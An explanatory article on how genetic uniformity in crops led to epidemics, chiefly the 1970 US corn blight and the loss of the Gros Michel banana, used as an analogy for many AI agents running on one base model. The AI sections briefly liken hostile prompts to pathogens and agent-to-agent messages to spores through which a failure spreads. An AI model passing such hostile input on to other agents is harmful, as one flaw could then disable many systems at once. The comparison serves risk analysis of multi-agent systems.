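# Crop genetic uniformity and epidemics as an analogy for AI model monoculture

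## What does it mean for crops, or AI agents, to be uniform?

A crop is genetically uniform when the plants in a field, or in a whole region, carry the same genes, or at least the same version of a gene that determines whether a disease can harm them. Scientists who study plant disease have linked this uniformity to some of the best-known crop failures. The three cited most often are the potato blight behind the Irish famine of the 1840s, the disease that drove the Gros Michel banana out of world trade in the twentieth century, and the blight that spread through American corn in 1970. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite the same three as warnings about model monoculture, in which very many AI systems run on one trained model.

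Computer security researchers used the comparison in the 2000s to warn about nearly every computer running the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) started from it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a study of employers who all screen applicants with one algorithm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and call the resulting failure "monoculture collapse".

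### How a crop becomes uniform

Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents, so seedlings normally differ from one another. Farmers and breeders can produce uniform plants in several ways, depending on the species.

With potatoes they skip sex altogether. A grower plants a tuber, which is an underground stem swollen with stored food, and the plant that sprouts from it is a copy of the one that made the tuber. The glossary of the American Phytopathological Society, the professional body for plant pathologists, lists this under vegetative propagation, along with growing plants from cuttings and bulbs. Commercial bananas, apples, citrus and sugarcane work on the same principle: breeders pick out one promising plant and multiply it. The result is a clone, a group of plants copied from one individual without sex and so almost genetically identical. (Almost, because small mutations creep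 in over time.)

Corn takes more effort to make uniform because the plants naturally exchange pollen with their neighbors, which keeps a field genetically mixed. Breeders fertilize plants with their own pollen for generations until they have an inbred line, in which the plants are nearly identical and each plant's two copies of every gene match. They then cross two such lines. Every seed inherits the same set of genes from the mother and the same set from the father, so the hybrid plants match one another, even though the two sets within each plant differ considerably. *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), a US National Research Council study, rates such hybrids as uniform as clones. Wheat takes less effort because it pollinates itself, and a wheat variety, or cultivar (a named cultivated form of a crop with its own characteristics), typically traces back to one selected plant.

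A country's farms can also converge on a few varieties. In the United States in 1969, according to figures the Council reprinted, two pea varieties covered 96 percent of the land planted with peas, and four potato varieties covered 72 percent of the potato land. Breeders used six inbred lines to produce the hybrids that covered 71 percent of the corn land. The same table lists 82 potato varieties and 269 wheat varieties, so farmers appeared to have other choices. The corn breeder Donald Duvick argued from 1981 seed-industry data that diversity had grown since 1969. A later critic, Smith, replied that many of the newer varieties shared ancestors, so the number of named varieties could rise while their genes stayed much the same.

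Growers want uniform crops because plants that ripen together at the same height suit a harvesting machine, and because buyers want produce of even quality. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Heterogeneous Populations of Common Bean* attributes the uniformity of bean varieties mainly to the requirements for registering and maintaining a variety, and only partly to shoppers' preferences. Breeders get steady improvement by crossing the best existing lines with each other, while an unfamiliar plant brings in unwanted genes along with the useful one. The Council credits better varieties with about half of the yield gains in four major US crops over the preceding 30 to 50 years. It also notes that farmers generally don't worry about the risk of uniformity until a harvest suffers, and that they count on breeders to have a replacement ready.

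### Two meanings of "monoculture"

People who discuss crop uniformity often use the word monoculture, but with different meanings. The United States Department of Agriculture's *Monoculture in Agriculture* (1973) defines it as the dominance of a single species in an area's farm production, and treats genetic sameness within the species as a separate condition that makes monoculture more dangerous. *Host mixtures for plant disease control* uses the word for a single plant genotype, or genetic makeup, grown over a large area.

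A traditional farmer's maize field may hold one species but a great deal of genetic variety, which makes it a monoculture in the species sense but not the genetic one. For this reason, *What to call a monoculture if it isnt a monoculture* (2011), a discussion on a blog about agricultural biodiversity, includes a proposal to apply the word mainly to genetically uniform stands. CSANR's *Defending the Proper Use of Monoculture*, a post from an agricultural center at Washington State University, argues for the species sense and objects to a different confusion, between growing one crop in a field and growing it there year after year. You can photograph a monoculture, the post explains, but it takes several seasons to see repeated cropping. By that definition, almost every farmer practices monoculture, including organic farmers.

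The narrower meaning usually matters more for disease, because many pathogens can attack some varieties of a species but not others. It is also closer to the meaning in computing, where monoculture means that nearly everyone uses the same program or model. If everyone used AI language models but chose among many unrelated ones, the situation would resemble a country that grows only wheat, but in many varieties.

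### What an epidemic needs

A pathogen is an organism that causes disease, such as a fungus or a water mold (a fungus-like organism, such as the one that causes potato blight). A plant is susceptible to a pathogen that can damage it and resistant to one it can withstand. A race is a form of a pathogen that can attack some varieties but not others, so a variety may resist one race of a fungus and be susceptible to another.

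Breeders say that resistance "breaks down" when a variety that used to stay healthy starts to get sick. The National Research Council points out that the plant has not changed and would still withstand the old race of the pathogen. Natural selection has favored a new race that can get past the plant's defenses. *Super-races are not likely to dominate a fungal population* describes the boom-and-bust cycle that follows in intensive monocultures, where a resistant variety does well until the pathogen adapts to it, then becomes susceptible, and breeders have to start again.

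Even a virulent pathogen, one able to cause disease in the host at hand, can't do much in the wrong weather. Students of plant pathology learn this as the disease triangle, whose history Francl (2001), in *The Disease Triangle*, traces to a drawing most likely first published in 1960. Disease requires three things at once:

- a susceptible host
- a virulent pathogen
- an environment that favors the disease

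If any of the three factors is missing, there is no disease. Francl also describes a quantitative version of the triangle, in which the length of each side represents the strength of one factor and the area represents the amount of disease. A partly resistant host shortens its side and shrinks the area. If any side falls to zero, the triangle collapses into a line with no area, which means no disease.

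The triangle fits plant disease better than human disease. A plant can't move away from bad weather, stores little heat and lacks a mammal's elaborate immune system, so its genetic makeup matters more. Some pathologists add time as a further dimension, because the three conditions have to coincide for long enough. Infection usually takes minutes to hours, and symptoms can take much longer to appear. Others would add people, because they irrigate fields and plant large areas with genetically similar crops. Francl's argument against adding people is that a domesticated plant is already so much a product of farming that the triangle includes human influence without a separate corner for it.

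According to the Council, the risk of crop failure from any hazard rises with how uniform the plants are in the trait that makes them susceptible and how much land they cover. If the hazard is a living attacker, the risk also rises when it disperses easily and the weather helps it multiply. Many fungi disperse by spores, tiny reproductive bodies that the wind can carry from field to field. But a fungus that lives in the soil and doesn't travel in seed may produce a new race in a single field and stay there for decades.

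### Genetic vulnerability

The Council complained in 1993 that people had used the term "genetic vulnerability" to stir up fears of disaster, often without explaining it. It defined the term as the condition of a crop that is "uniformly susceptible to a pest, pathogen, or environment hazard" because of its genetic makeup, which creates a potential for disaster.

Both words in "uniformly susceptible" are needed. Uniformity alone doesn't make a crop vulnerable. A field of identical plants that all resist the local races of a fungus is healthy, at least until a new race appears. A genetically varied population can also be susceptible throughout. Chestnut blight, a fungal disease, virtually destroyed the American chestnut even though the trees varied widely genetically, because they had no adequate defense against it. The Council calls such cases unusual. American corn in 1970 was between these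 two extremes, since its many varieties shared one dangerous trait.

The Council found that, more often, farmers grow similar varieties over large areas, season after season, and those varieties all depend on the same gene for resistance to an important disease. It called this reliance on a single source of resistance "arguably, the crux of the problem." Overall similarity is therefore at best a rough guide to whether varieties will fail together. Two varieties can differ in height, yield and color and still both fail if a new race of the pathogen can overcome the resistance gene they share.

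That makes vulnerability hard to measure. An assessor needs to know how much land each variety covers, which pathogens are changing and in what direction, and how far the leading varieties share their important genes. By 1993 the US Department of Agriculture had stopped collecting figures on the land planted with each variety, and seed companies kept their sales data private. Shared genes were even harder to assess, because pedigrees usually don't show where a resistance gene came from. Such an assessment produces a pattern of overlapping trends rather than a single score.

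### What AI agents have in common

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the (often billions of) numbers that determine how it responds to text. Because weights are digital, a developer can run any number of exact copies of the model.

An agent is a model set up to pursue tasks over many steps with tools. Reid and colleagues describe the software that surrounds the model. This software turns the model's output into actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and feeds the results back as new text. It may also store notes that serve as memory. Many agents work in a repeated loop of planning, acting and receiving the result. The base model is the trained model that developers start with, before they add prompts, tools or further training to make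 agents.

By changing the tools and the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, a company can turn one base model into an agent that handles new hires, another that sets up their computer accounts and a third that runs payroll. Reid and colleagues call the use of a single base model the status quo. Making agents truly different costs money, and a standard model is easier to maintain and more predictable. Growers plant one variety for similar reasons.

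Agents made this way share the same weights but have different contexts. An agent's context is all the text the model is given at a particular moment, including its instructions, the documents it has opened, the messages it has received, and its notes from earlier work. Different contexts can produce very different behavior, and sometimes even a small change in the wording of a request does. The same context can also produce different responses, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates.

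Unlike a prompt, further training changes a model's weights, so two agents built from the same base model but with different further training are related but not identical. Reid and colleagues still count specialized variants of one base model as a monoculture.

### The comparison, term by term

| In a crop | Among AI agents | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Agent | The individual that can fail |
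| Genes | Weights | What the individuals have in common |
| Pathogen | Harmful input, such as a hostile prompt or an unusual case that the model mishandles | What sets off the failure |
| Spores | Messages from one agent to another | How the failure travels |
| Weather | Conditions of use, such as the task, the tools and the amount of human checking | What helps or hinders the failure |

On this reading, a variety corresponds to a base model. A mixture, meaning several varieties planted together, corresponds to a set of agents built on several base models.

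The table covers two ways for many individuals to fail. One is a shared weakness, a flaw in every member of a population that lets a single cause make them all fail. Drought can do this to a uniform crop, killing every plant without any plant infecting another. The other is spread, in which the failure passes from one individual to the next. A blight on a uniform potato field involves both, since the spores come from neighboring plants and every plant they land on has the same susceptibility. With AI agents, a thousand copies might each mishandle the same kind of document without exchanging a message, or one agent might make a mistake and pass it on to the rest.

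## What happened to American corn in 1970?

Southern corn leaf blight is a fungal disease that caused American farmers little trouble until 1969. In 1970 a new race of the fungus spread from Florida to Canada in about six months and, together with drought, cut the national corn harvest by about 15 percent. The new race did its worst damage to plants with an inherited trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm (T-cytoplasm). Seed companies had bred that trait into most of the country's corn over the previous decade.

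### Why seed companies adopted T-cytoplasm

A corn plant carries its male flowers in the tassel at the top and its female flowers on the ears lower down. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines in neighboring rows and harvests seed from only one of them, the female parent. The seed is hybrid only if the pollen came from the other line, so the female rows must not shed any pollen. For decades companies hired crews to pull the tassels off those rows by hand, a job called detasseling. The crews had a great many tassels to pull every summer once hybrid corn became standard. By the end of the 1930s all the corn in the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, was hybrid, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), a history note built around the recollections of the plant pathologist Gayle Worf.

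T-cytoplasm made the job unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the material that surrounds the nucleus of a cell. It contains the mitochondria, small structures that supply the cell with energy and have some DNA of their own, which a corn plant inherits only from its mother. Breeders found a Texas variety whose cytoplasm made the pollen sterile, and they used it in three steps:

1. The breeder pollinates a T-cytoplasm plant with a favored inbred line, then pollinates the offspring with the same line again, and so on. Each cross halves what is left of the Texas plant's nuclear genes, so after seven crosses less than 1 percent remains. The cytoplasm, which comes from the mother each time, stays Texan.
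2. The company plants this sterile version of the line as the female parent, next to a male parent that carries "restorer" genes in its nucleus.
3. The hybrid seed inherits T-cytoplasm from its mother and restorer genes from its father. The farmer's plants therefore make normal pollen and set grain, even though they still have T-cytoplasm.

Companies had other kinds of male sterility to choose from. According to Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, they preferred the Texas kind because it didn't break down in hot weather. It came into wide use in the early 1960s. In *The Corn Blight Problem*, a report from Purdue University's remote sensing laboratory, Bauer estimates that corn with Texas sterility made up 85 to 90 percent of the 1970 crop. Other estimates are around 80 percent.

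The hybrids that shared this cytoplasm differed in their nuclear genes, and so in height, yield and the length of their growing season. The National Research Council counted 197 publicly released inbred lines of corn in 1969, and even the six leading lines were distinct. But a breeder could give any of these lines T-cytoplasm through the same series of crosses. A farmer who planted several hybrids as a precaution would probably have had the same mitochondria in all of them.

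### One protein with two effects

The sterility comes from a mitochondrial gene called T-*urf13*, which only T-cytoplasm corn has. The gene formed by accident from spliced pieces of other genes. About 88 percent of its sequence comes from DNA that doesn't normally code for a protein, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* (Arun, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2011). T-*urf13* does code for one, URF13, which lodges in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion.

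The mitochondrion pumps hydrogen ions across that membrane and draws energy from their flow back, so the membrane must not leak. The new race of the blight fungus, race T, produces T-toxin, which binds to URF13. The protein then changes shape and opens a pore, ions pour through, and the mitochondrion stops supplying energy. The cell dies, and the fungus feeds on the dead tissue. Corn with normal cytoplasm has no URF13 for the toxin to bind. Race T can still infect such a plant, but the toxin no longer gives it an advantage.

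It is less clear how URF13 makes pollen sterile. In T-cytoplasm corn, mitochondria degenerate in the anthers, the parts of the flower that make pollen, but look normal elsewhere in the plant. One hypothesis is that young anthers contain a natural substance that acts on URF13 as the toxin does. Another is that URF13 slightly impairs mitochondria throughout the plant and that anthers, for unknown reasons, are affected more. Arun and colleagues tried to produce sterility in tobacco by inserting the gene and switching it on only in the anthers, but to their surprise nearly all the plants were fertile. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, a more recent study of sterility in rapeseed, attributes URF13's sterility effect to one toxic mechanism and the pores to another in its discussion.

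In T-cytoplasm, the sterility that breeders wanted and the susceptibility to disease both depend on the same protein. Geneticists call the gene for this protein pleiotropic, meaning that it affects more than one trait. If two neighboring genes had caused these traits, breeders might have separated them with enough crosses.

The fungus had changed too. The older form, race O, had lived in American cornfields since at least the 1920s without doing much harm. Condon, Leng and colleagues (2013) compared the DNA of the two races in *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. Race T has about 1.2 million DNA bases that race O lacks, including the genes for making T-toxin. These genes are probably much older than the epidemic. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found related genes in nine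 other fungal species and concluded that the blight fungus had acquired its set from another species, though they couldn't say how.

Leonard (1977), in *Virulence, Temperature Optima, and Competitive Abilities of Isolines*, measured how much the toxin helped the fungus reproduce. He bred strains of race T and race O that were otherwise very similar, sprayed equal mixtures of them onto corn plants in a greenhouse, collected the new spores and repeated the process for five generations. On T-cytoplasm corn, race T reproduced 43 percent more per generation than race O. Over five generations, that advantage would raise race T from half of the population to about 86 percent. On normal corn, race T reproduced about 12 percent less than race O, but this difference was not statistically significant. Race T thus had a large advantage only where T-cytoplasm corn was common, which by the late 1960s was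 almost everywhere in the United States.

### The warnings

The first warning came from the Philippines. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new race there to 1961. *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reposted chapter from a 1985 book highly critical of the seed industry, describes two reports published in 1962 and 1965, in which Philippine breeders found the blight severely damaging hybrids made from American T-cytoplasm lines. The breeders had seen the damage as early as 1957.

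American scientists followed this up. Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, obtained the same inbred lines in both kinds of cytoplasm and exposed them to the blight fungus in 1963. He found no difference and didn't publish the result. His fungus was not race T, so the test could not have revealed the weakness. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid corn company, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no American evidence of a difference either. He suggested that T-cytoplasm might make plants slightly less vigorous and that conditions in the Philippines made this worse. In MPR's 1984 radio report *Crop seeds, part 1*, Duvick said breeders hadn't known that the sterility came with a susceptibility to blight.

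By then they had received a second and much more direct warning. In the fall of 1967 a seed producer near Hancock, Wisconsin, noticed strange symptoms on his corn, and Worf took samples to his laboratory. The cause was a different fungus, a species of *Phyllosticta*, and Worf and his colleagues named the disease yellow leaf blight. The next spring was cool and wet, and the disease broke out across the state. In fields where companies grew hybrid seed, it badly damaged the female rows, which had T-cytoplasm, but hardly affected the male rows beside them.

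Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted pairs of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with T-cytoplasm were susceptible and their counterparts were resistant, which was strong evidence that the cytoplasm was responsible. In the fall of 1968 Worf presented the results to a meeting of seed producers and suggested going back to normal cytoplasm for the most vulnerable sites. The trade's chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote down this exchange from memory in 2020, more than 50 years later, but he and Arny had published their comparison of the inbreds in 1970.

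At least one company had gone back to an older kind of hybrid on its own initiative. According to Doyle, Funk Brothers of Illinois did so after noticing in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to mild strains of blight. In 1970 it had resistant seed to sell when its competitors were short of it.

In 1969, southern corn leaf blight caused unusual damage, rotting ears and toppling stalks in scattered fields in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana. By September, Hooker had isolated race T from an Illinois field, but seed for the next season was already in storage. In the spring of 1970, after further experiments, he wrote that American hybrids varied in their inbred parents but were nearly all alike in their cytoplasm. He warned that most of the crop was "uniformly susceptible and exposed to a pathogen capable of developing in epiphytotic proportions" (an epiphytotic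 is a plant epidemic). The paper came out in August, after the epidemic had reached the Corn Belt.

Hooker's discovery therefore came too late to save the 1970 crop. The Wisconsin result came early enough for companies to have grown some normal seed, but it concerned another disease, and acting on it would have meant paying for detasseling again. Iowa farmers later sued some sixty seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the susceptibility before 1969, perhaps as early as 1962. The Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the case as an improper class action. In the individual suits that followed, some farmers won settlements that covered only their court costs, and the courts never determined what the companies had known.

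### From Florida to the Corn Belt

Growers near Belle Glade in southern Florida reported the blight in February 1970. By mid-May it was heavy in southern Alabama and Mississippi, and by June 18 it covered all of Florida and had reached coastal Texas. Moist winds then carried huge numbers of spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and Missouri, and from there into Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio. By late August observers had found it in Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Most Corn Belt farmers did not know the blight was coming when they planted their fields.

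A spore needs only a thin film of water to infect a leaf. Tan spots appear within a day or so, mostly on the lower leaves at first, and splashing rain and wind carry new spores to the leaves above. The fungus can start reproducing within 60 hours of landing and completes a generation about every ten days. On a very susceptible plant, the spots merge and kill the leaves in 10 to 14 days. The fungus may also rot the stalk and ear.

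The blight needed warm, wet weather to become severe. In *Southern Corn Leaf Blight Development Relative to Temperature, Moisture, and Fungicide Applications*, Schenck and Stelter found that the disease became severe in Florida fields after several consecutive nights that stayed at 20°C or warmer, with the air saturated for at least six hours. Much of the eastern United States had a warm, wet summer in 1970, while the western Corn Belt had a drought that hurt the corn but also held back the blight.

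Terry Williams, a research scientist at Pioneer, gave his father enough seed of a new hybrid to plant 15 acres near Vincennes, Indiana. Pioneer hadn't yet converted the hybrid to T-cytoplasm, so it still had normal cytoplasm. Williams recalled that the field stood out so clearly that farmers drove from all over to see it and ask what his father had done differently. In badly drained fields and river bottoms, he said, susceptible corn often yielded only 10 to 15 bushels an acre. The new hybrid also differed from neighboring corn in its nuclear genes, so the comparison is less clean than the one in the Wisconsin plots, but it fits their result.

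### The size of the loss

On July 1, 1970, the corn crop was forecast to yield 83.1 bushels an acre, but the December estimate was 71.7, slightly under 14 percent lower. Total production was about 700 million bushels below an original forecast of 4.8 billion, which matches the 15 percent loss that Bauer reports.

Both figures compare the harvest with a forecast, so they include anything that went wrong after the forecast. Bauer states that this included severe drought in some areas. Good weather also gave several northern states better yields than normal. Hooker noted in 1972 that this offset some of the damage elsewhere, so the national average doesn't show the full damage from the blight. Nobody seems to have separated these effects properly.

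Later estimates of the loss are stated confidently but range from 15 to 30 percent of the crop. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, put it at about 16 percent, worth some $8 billion in today's money. Shike's figure is 25 percent, and *Genetic basis of resistance to southern corn leaf blight* gives 20 to 30 percent and attributes all of it to the disease. Doyle reports a loss of 15 percent but also a loss of 1.02 billion bushels, which would be more than a fifth of the forecast crop. The best-supported figure is 15 or 16 percent, provided that it covers blight and drought together.

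The damage was uneven. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and some farmers lost whole fields. Most other Americans barely noticed, because the country had grain in reserve and could feed other grains to livestock. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes said the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

### The 1971 season and the return to detasseling

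Once Hooker's group had found the cause, the obvious cure was to plant corn with normal cytoplasm. But seed takes a season to grow. Companies raised extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by spring they had only enough new resistant seed for about 23 percent of the 1971 crop. With partly resistant seed from existing stocks, there was enough for half a crop, according to Shike. Companies sent much of the new seed to the South, hoping to create a buffer against the blight's northward spread. They sold susceptible seed in western and northern states that had escaped the worst of the blight, and many Midwestern farmers got blends of the two. A black market developed, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload of resistant seed.

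The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt, so it was present there earlier in 1971 than in 1970. By July observers had found it in 581 counties in 28 states. Yet that year's crop set a record for yield. Purdue's survey teams checked fields across the Corn Belt in the last week of August. They found slight or mild infection on about 55 percent of the corn land and moderate or severe infection on less than 20 percent, including about 5 percent where it was severe.

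Farmers had planted more resistant seed than forecasters expected, which helped, but Bauer considered the weather the most important factor. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks early, so much of the crop was nearly mature before the blight could build up. Cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August then slowed the fungus and was ideal for filling the ears with grain. In terms of the disease triangle, the pathogen was present and a large part of the crop was still susceptible, but the environment didn't favor disease. Those few weeks of weather are much of the reason the epidemic is known for lasting only one year.

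By the 1972 season companies had enough resistant seed for everyone, and they had gone back to detasseling. The average price of corn seed rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to about $25 in 1974, which Doyle attributes to the difficulty of producing resistant seed. Race T declined relative to race O in the South once the T-cytoplasm corn was gone, as Leonard's greenhouse results would predict. It persisted for several years in the cooler North, probably because the original strain happened to suit cool weather. Australia had a similar epidemic. South Africa had an outbreak in 1974 and, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, also withdrew T-cytoplasm from its breeding programs.

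### A lesson about uniformity, or bad luck?

*Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, published by the National Academy of Sciences in 1972, blamed the epidemic on "a quirk in the technology" that had made American corn plants, in one sense, "as alike as identical twins", so that whatever made one susceptible made them all susceptible. It found most of the other major crops it examined similarly uniform and vulnerable, and recommended that breeders broaden the genetic base. Most later accounts follow this reading. Bruns, for instance, ends by warning seed companies never again to purify crops to such an extent.

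The comparison with twins holds only "in one sense", because the fungus exploited the corn's shared T-cytoplasm rather than its fairly uniform nuclear genes. Race T would have had little advantage if the same few inbred lines had carried normal cytoplasm, and the epidemic could have been just as bad among hundreds of unrelated lines with T-cytoplasm. The case is therefore evidence about one shared trait rather than overall similarity.

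Balint-Kurti and Pataky object to the blame. Textbooks have presented the epidemic for fifty years as a catastrophic mistake by breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity. In their view it was an unusual and unlucky consequence of a real advance in seed production, and publicly funded scientists then resolved it quickly and well. (Pataky had told Shike some years earlier that the blight taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable", so he doesn't deny the danger.)

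There is a good case that the epidemic was bad luck. In almost every plant disease then known, resistance depended on genes in the nucleus, and Hooker thought in 1971 that breeders had had no reason to suspect the cytoplasm. The American tests of the 1960s had found no problem with it. Condon, Leng and colleagues describe the epidemic as an unfortunate coincidence of two rare events, a rearrangement of DNA in the plant and another in the fungus.

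But the epidemic was not purely bad luck. Yellow leaf blight, caused by a different fungus, attacked corn with the same trait at about the same time, using a similar toxin. Condon, Elliott and colleagues found that the two fungi had not passed the toxin genes between them in that period, so a single chance event is unlikely to explain both diseases. More likely, tens of millions of acres of T-cytoplasm corn gave a great advantage to any fungus that could make such a toxin, however rare it had been before. Breeders also had a precedent from the 1940s, when a relative of the corn blight fungus destroyed oats in 20 states. Its toxin worked only on varieties into which breeders had recently introduced a gene for resistance to another disease, crown rust.

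It was bad luck that the useful trait turned out to be dangerous, and that is a fair defense of the breeders who adopted it, at least until 1968. But the damage reached from Florida to Minnesota because so much of the crop had the trait.

Another objection is that the epidemic wasn't much of a disaster. A reader of a blog about agricultural biodiversity once showed crop scientists a chart of about 70 years of US corn yields with the dates removed and asked them to pick out the blight year, but nobody could. *Blight is right*, a post on the blog, repeats the exercise and agrees that 1970 hardly stands out from the rising trend. Even with the trend removed, the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 look worse.

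The author still blamed uniformity, arguing that the weather in 1970 had been fine. Bauer's account of the drought undercuts that argument. Darrel Good, an expert on corn yields at the University of Illinois, told the author he was fairly sure the blight had caused the drop, but its effect was hard to separate from the weather's. One commenter on the post argued that alarming reports from a few places had led people to exaggerate the national effect. Others thought that a national average could hide heavy regional losses, and that an epidemic, unlike a heat wave, can keep growing from a small start.

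The reader who set the chart challenge was right that bad weather has cost American corn growers more in a single year than the blight did. But the chart can't show what caused the 1970 loss. The better evidence for that comes from the paired plantings in Wisconsin and from Leonard's greenhouse. The chart also can't show what a warm, wet August would have done in 1971, when much of the crop still had T-cytoplasm and the fungus was already in the Corn Belt.

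## Why did the Gros Michel banana disappear from world trade?

Until about 1960, nearly all bananas exported from Latin America and the Caribbean were one variety, Gros Michel. It is extremely susceptible to Panama disease (also called Fusarium wilt), which is caused by a soil fungus. The disease ruined one plantation after another for about half a century. The export companies eventually ran short of uninfected land and switched to Cavendish bananas, which resisted the fungus.

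Two years after the blight, American corn growers had enough resistant seed to replant the same fields, but banana growers could not go back to Gros Michel on infested land because the fungus survives there for decades. The switch to Cavendish also left the export trade as uniform as before, and another form of the fungus is now killing Cavendish plants in Asia, Africa and South America.

### Why export bananas are clones

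Wild bananas are full of hard seeds. Gros Michel and Cavendish plants have three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two, and three sets don't divide evenly when a plant makes pollen and eggs. The plants therefore produce almost no working seeds, though their fruit still grows without pollination. Growers can't raise new plants from seed, so each new plant is a copy of an existing one. Growers traditionally cut off a sucker, a shoot from the plant's underground stem, and plant it elsewhere. Laboratories can also raise plantlets from scraps of tissue.

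A plantation of genetically identical plants won't produce the occasional resistant seedling that a grower could save, and breeders who try to cross the plants get very few seeds. Cavendish is a small family of clones, including Grand Nain and Williams, that differ only slightly.

*Panama Disease* (Ploetz, 2005) describes Gros Michel as close to an ideal export banana. It bore huge bunches of large, tasty fruit that was hard to bruise, so workers could load whole bunches onto trains and ships without packing them. Minor Keith, later a founder of the United Fruit Company, began building railroads in Costa Rica in 1871 and planted bananas along the tracks. By 1905 bananas had gone from a luxury to a cheap food.

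### How the fungus kills a banana plant

The fungus is *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*. Here "f. sp." stands for *forma specialis*, or special form, a group of strains defined by the host they attack. Race 1 is the variant that attacks Gros Michel.

*The Epidemiology of Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Pegg, Coates and colleagues, 2019) describes how an infection develops. Thick-walled resting spores lie in the soil until nutrients leaking from a nearby root cause them to germinate. The fungus enters the tip of a fine side root and grows into the xylem, which carries water up the plant. By one estimate, it reaches the underground stem from only about one infected root in 20.

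Once the fungus is inside the plant's water vessels, it spreads quickly. It makes spores, which the flowing water carries upward until they catch on the perforated plates between vessels. The spores germinate, grow through the holes and produce more spores on the other side. In one case, the fungus reached the top of a 12-meter plant in less than two weeks.

Both resistant and susceptible bananas defend themselves by plugging their vessels with gels and outgrowths of neighboring cells. A resistant plant does this quickly enough to seal the fungus in the roots. A susceptible plant reacts too late, when the fungus has already spread through much of it, and the blocked vessels cause a severe water shortage. The oldest leaves turn yellow and wilt first, then the younger ones, and the plant dies. Its decaying tissue releases new resting spores.

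Growers can't see any of this for two to six months after infection, partly because a banana plant has two or three times the water-carrying capacity it needs. As of 2019, Pegg and colleagues knew of no practical way to detect an infected plant before it showed symptoms, and no effective chemical treatment. The fungus can also live in the roots of weeds without making them sick. A lightly infested field can look clean for five years or more before banana roots meet the fungus. In The Star's *FAO scientists warn banana disease remains major threat to plantations worldwide* (2026), Victor Prada of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) says the form that attacks Cavendish stays in the soil for decades, and that growers have no effective control once it is established.

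### How people carried it

On its own, the fungus spreads slowly, mostly where a healthy plant's roots grow into the soil around a sick one. People carry it much farther. According to Pegg and colleagues, it spreads most effectively through infected planting material that looks healthy. In Taiwan, 30 to 40 percent of the symptom-free suckers that researchers took from a diseased plantation were infected, and such suckers may not show symptoms until two years after planting. A company that expanded by planting suckers from its own farms could therefore carry the disease to the new ones.

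Joseph Bancroft, the Australian doctor who first described the disease in the 1870s, had already advised growers to cut suckers open and inspect them before planting.

The fungus also travels in soil stuck to boots and machinery, and in flood and irrigation water. One researcher found 3,000 living spores on a machete that had cut through a single infected plant, though researchers have since questioned how much risk the plant's sap poses.

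### Half a century of losses

By 1910 the American plant pathologist Erwin Smith had isolated the fungus from Cuban bananas. He suspected from reports of the symptoms that it was also in Central America, Jamaica and Suriname. Panama was among the first countries to have major epidemics, which is why the wilt is called Panama disease.

Between 1940 and 1960, according to Ploetz, the disease took 30,000 hectares out of production in Honduras's Ulua Valley. It also completely destroyed operations of 4,000 hectares in Suriname and 6,000 hectares around Quepos, Costa Rica, within a decade. Ploetz puts the damage up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars. That includes the cost of establishing the plantations but not unemployment or abandoned villages.

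For a long time the companies responded to the disease by moving. They cleared rainforest on well-drained river soils, planted Gros Michel, and cleared more forest when the disease reached the new plantations. How long a plantation lasted depended partly on its soil. Researchers in Central America began to distinguish "short-life" from "long-life" soils, and the long-life soils seem to have contained microbes that competed with the fungus.

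United Fruit hired a young plant pathologist, Robert Stover, in the early 1950s to find a way to manage the disease. He introduced flood fallowing, in which growers flooded infested land to kill the fungus. Stover found that many of the resting spores died after 40 days in still water, but that the fungus could tolerate a lack of oxygen in soil for a long time. Flooding didn't save the variety. By then most of the best banana soils were infested and untouched land was becoming rare.

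The companies had known for decades that Panama disease was killing their plants. They kept Gros Michel because it remained very profitable and because replacing it meant rebuilding much of the business. Its replacement, Cavendish, bruises easily, and workers had to carry the bunches out of the fields on cableways, cut them into clusters called hands, wash off the sap that stains the peel, treat the fruit with fungicide and pack it in boxes. The changeover was well under way by 1962, when Stover published his monograph on the disease. The companies then lost interest in the disease, and research on it shrank.

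### How much of the damage came from uniformity?

The switch to Cavendish is the best evidence that the clone itself mattered. Growers planted Cavendish in the same soils where Gros Michel had grown, and it stayed productive there for decades. The fungus and the climate had not changed, so most of the difference must have come from the plant. If the companies had grown several varieties, only some of them susceptible to race 1, they would have lost part of their crop instead of nearly all of it. They would have had to choose those varieties carefully, though, because race 1 also attacks several others, including Silk and Pisang Awak.

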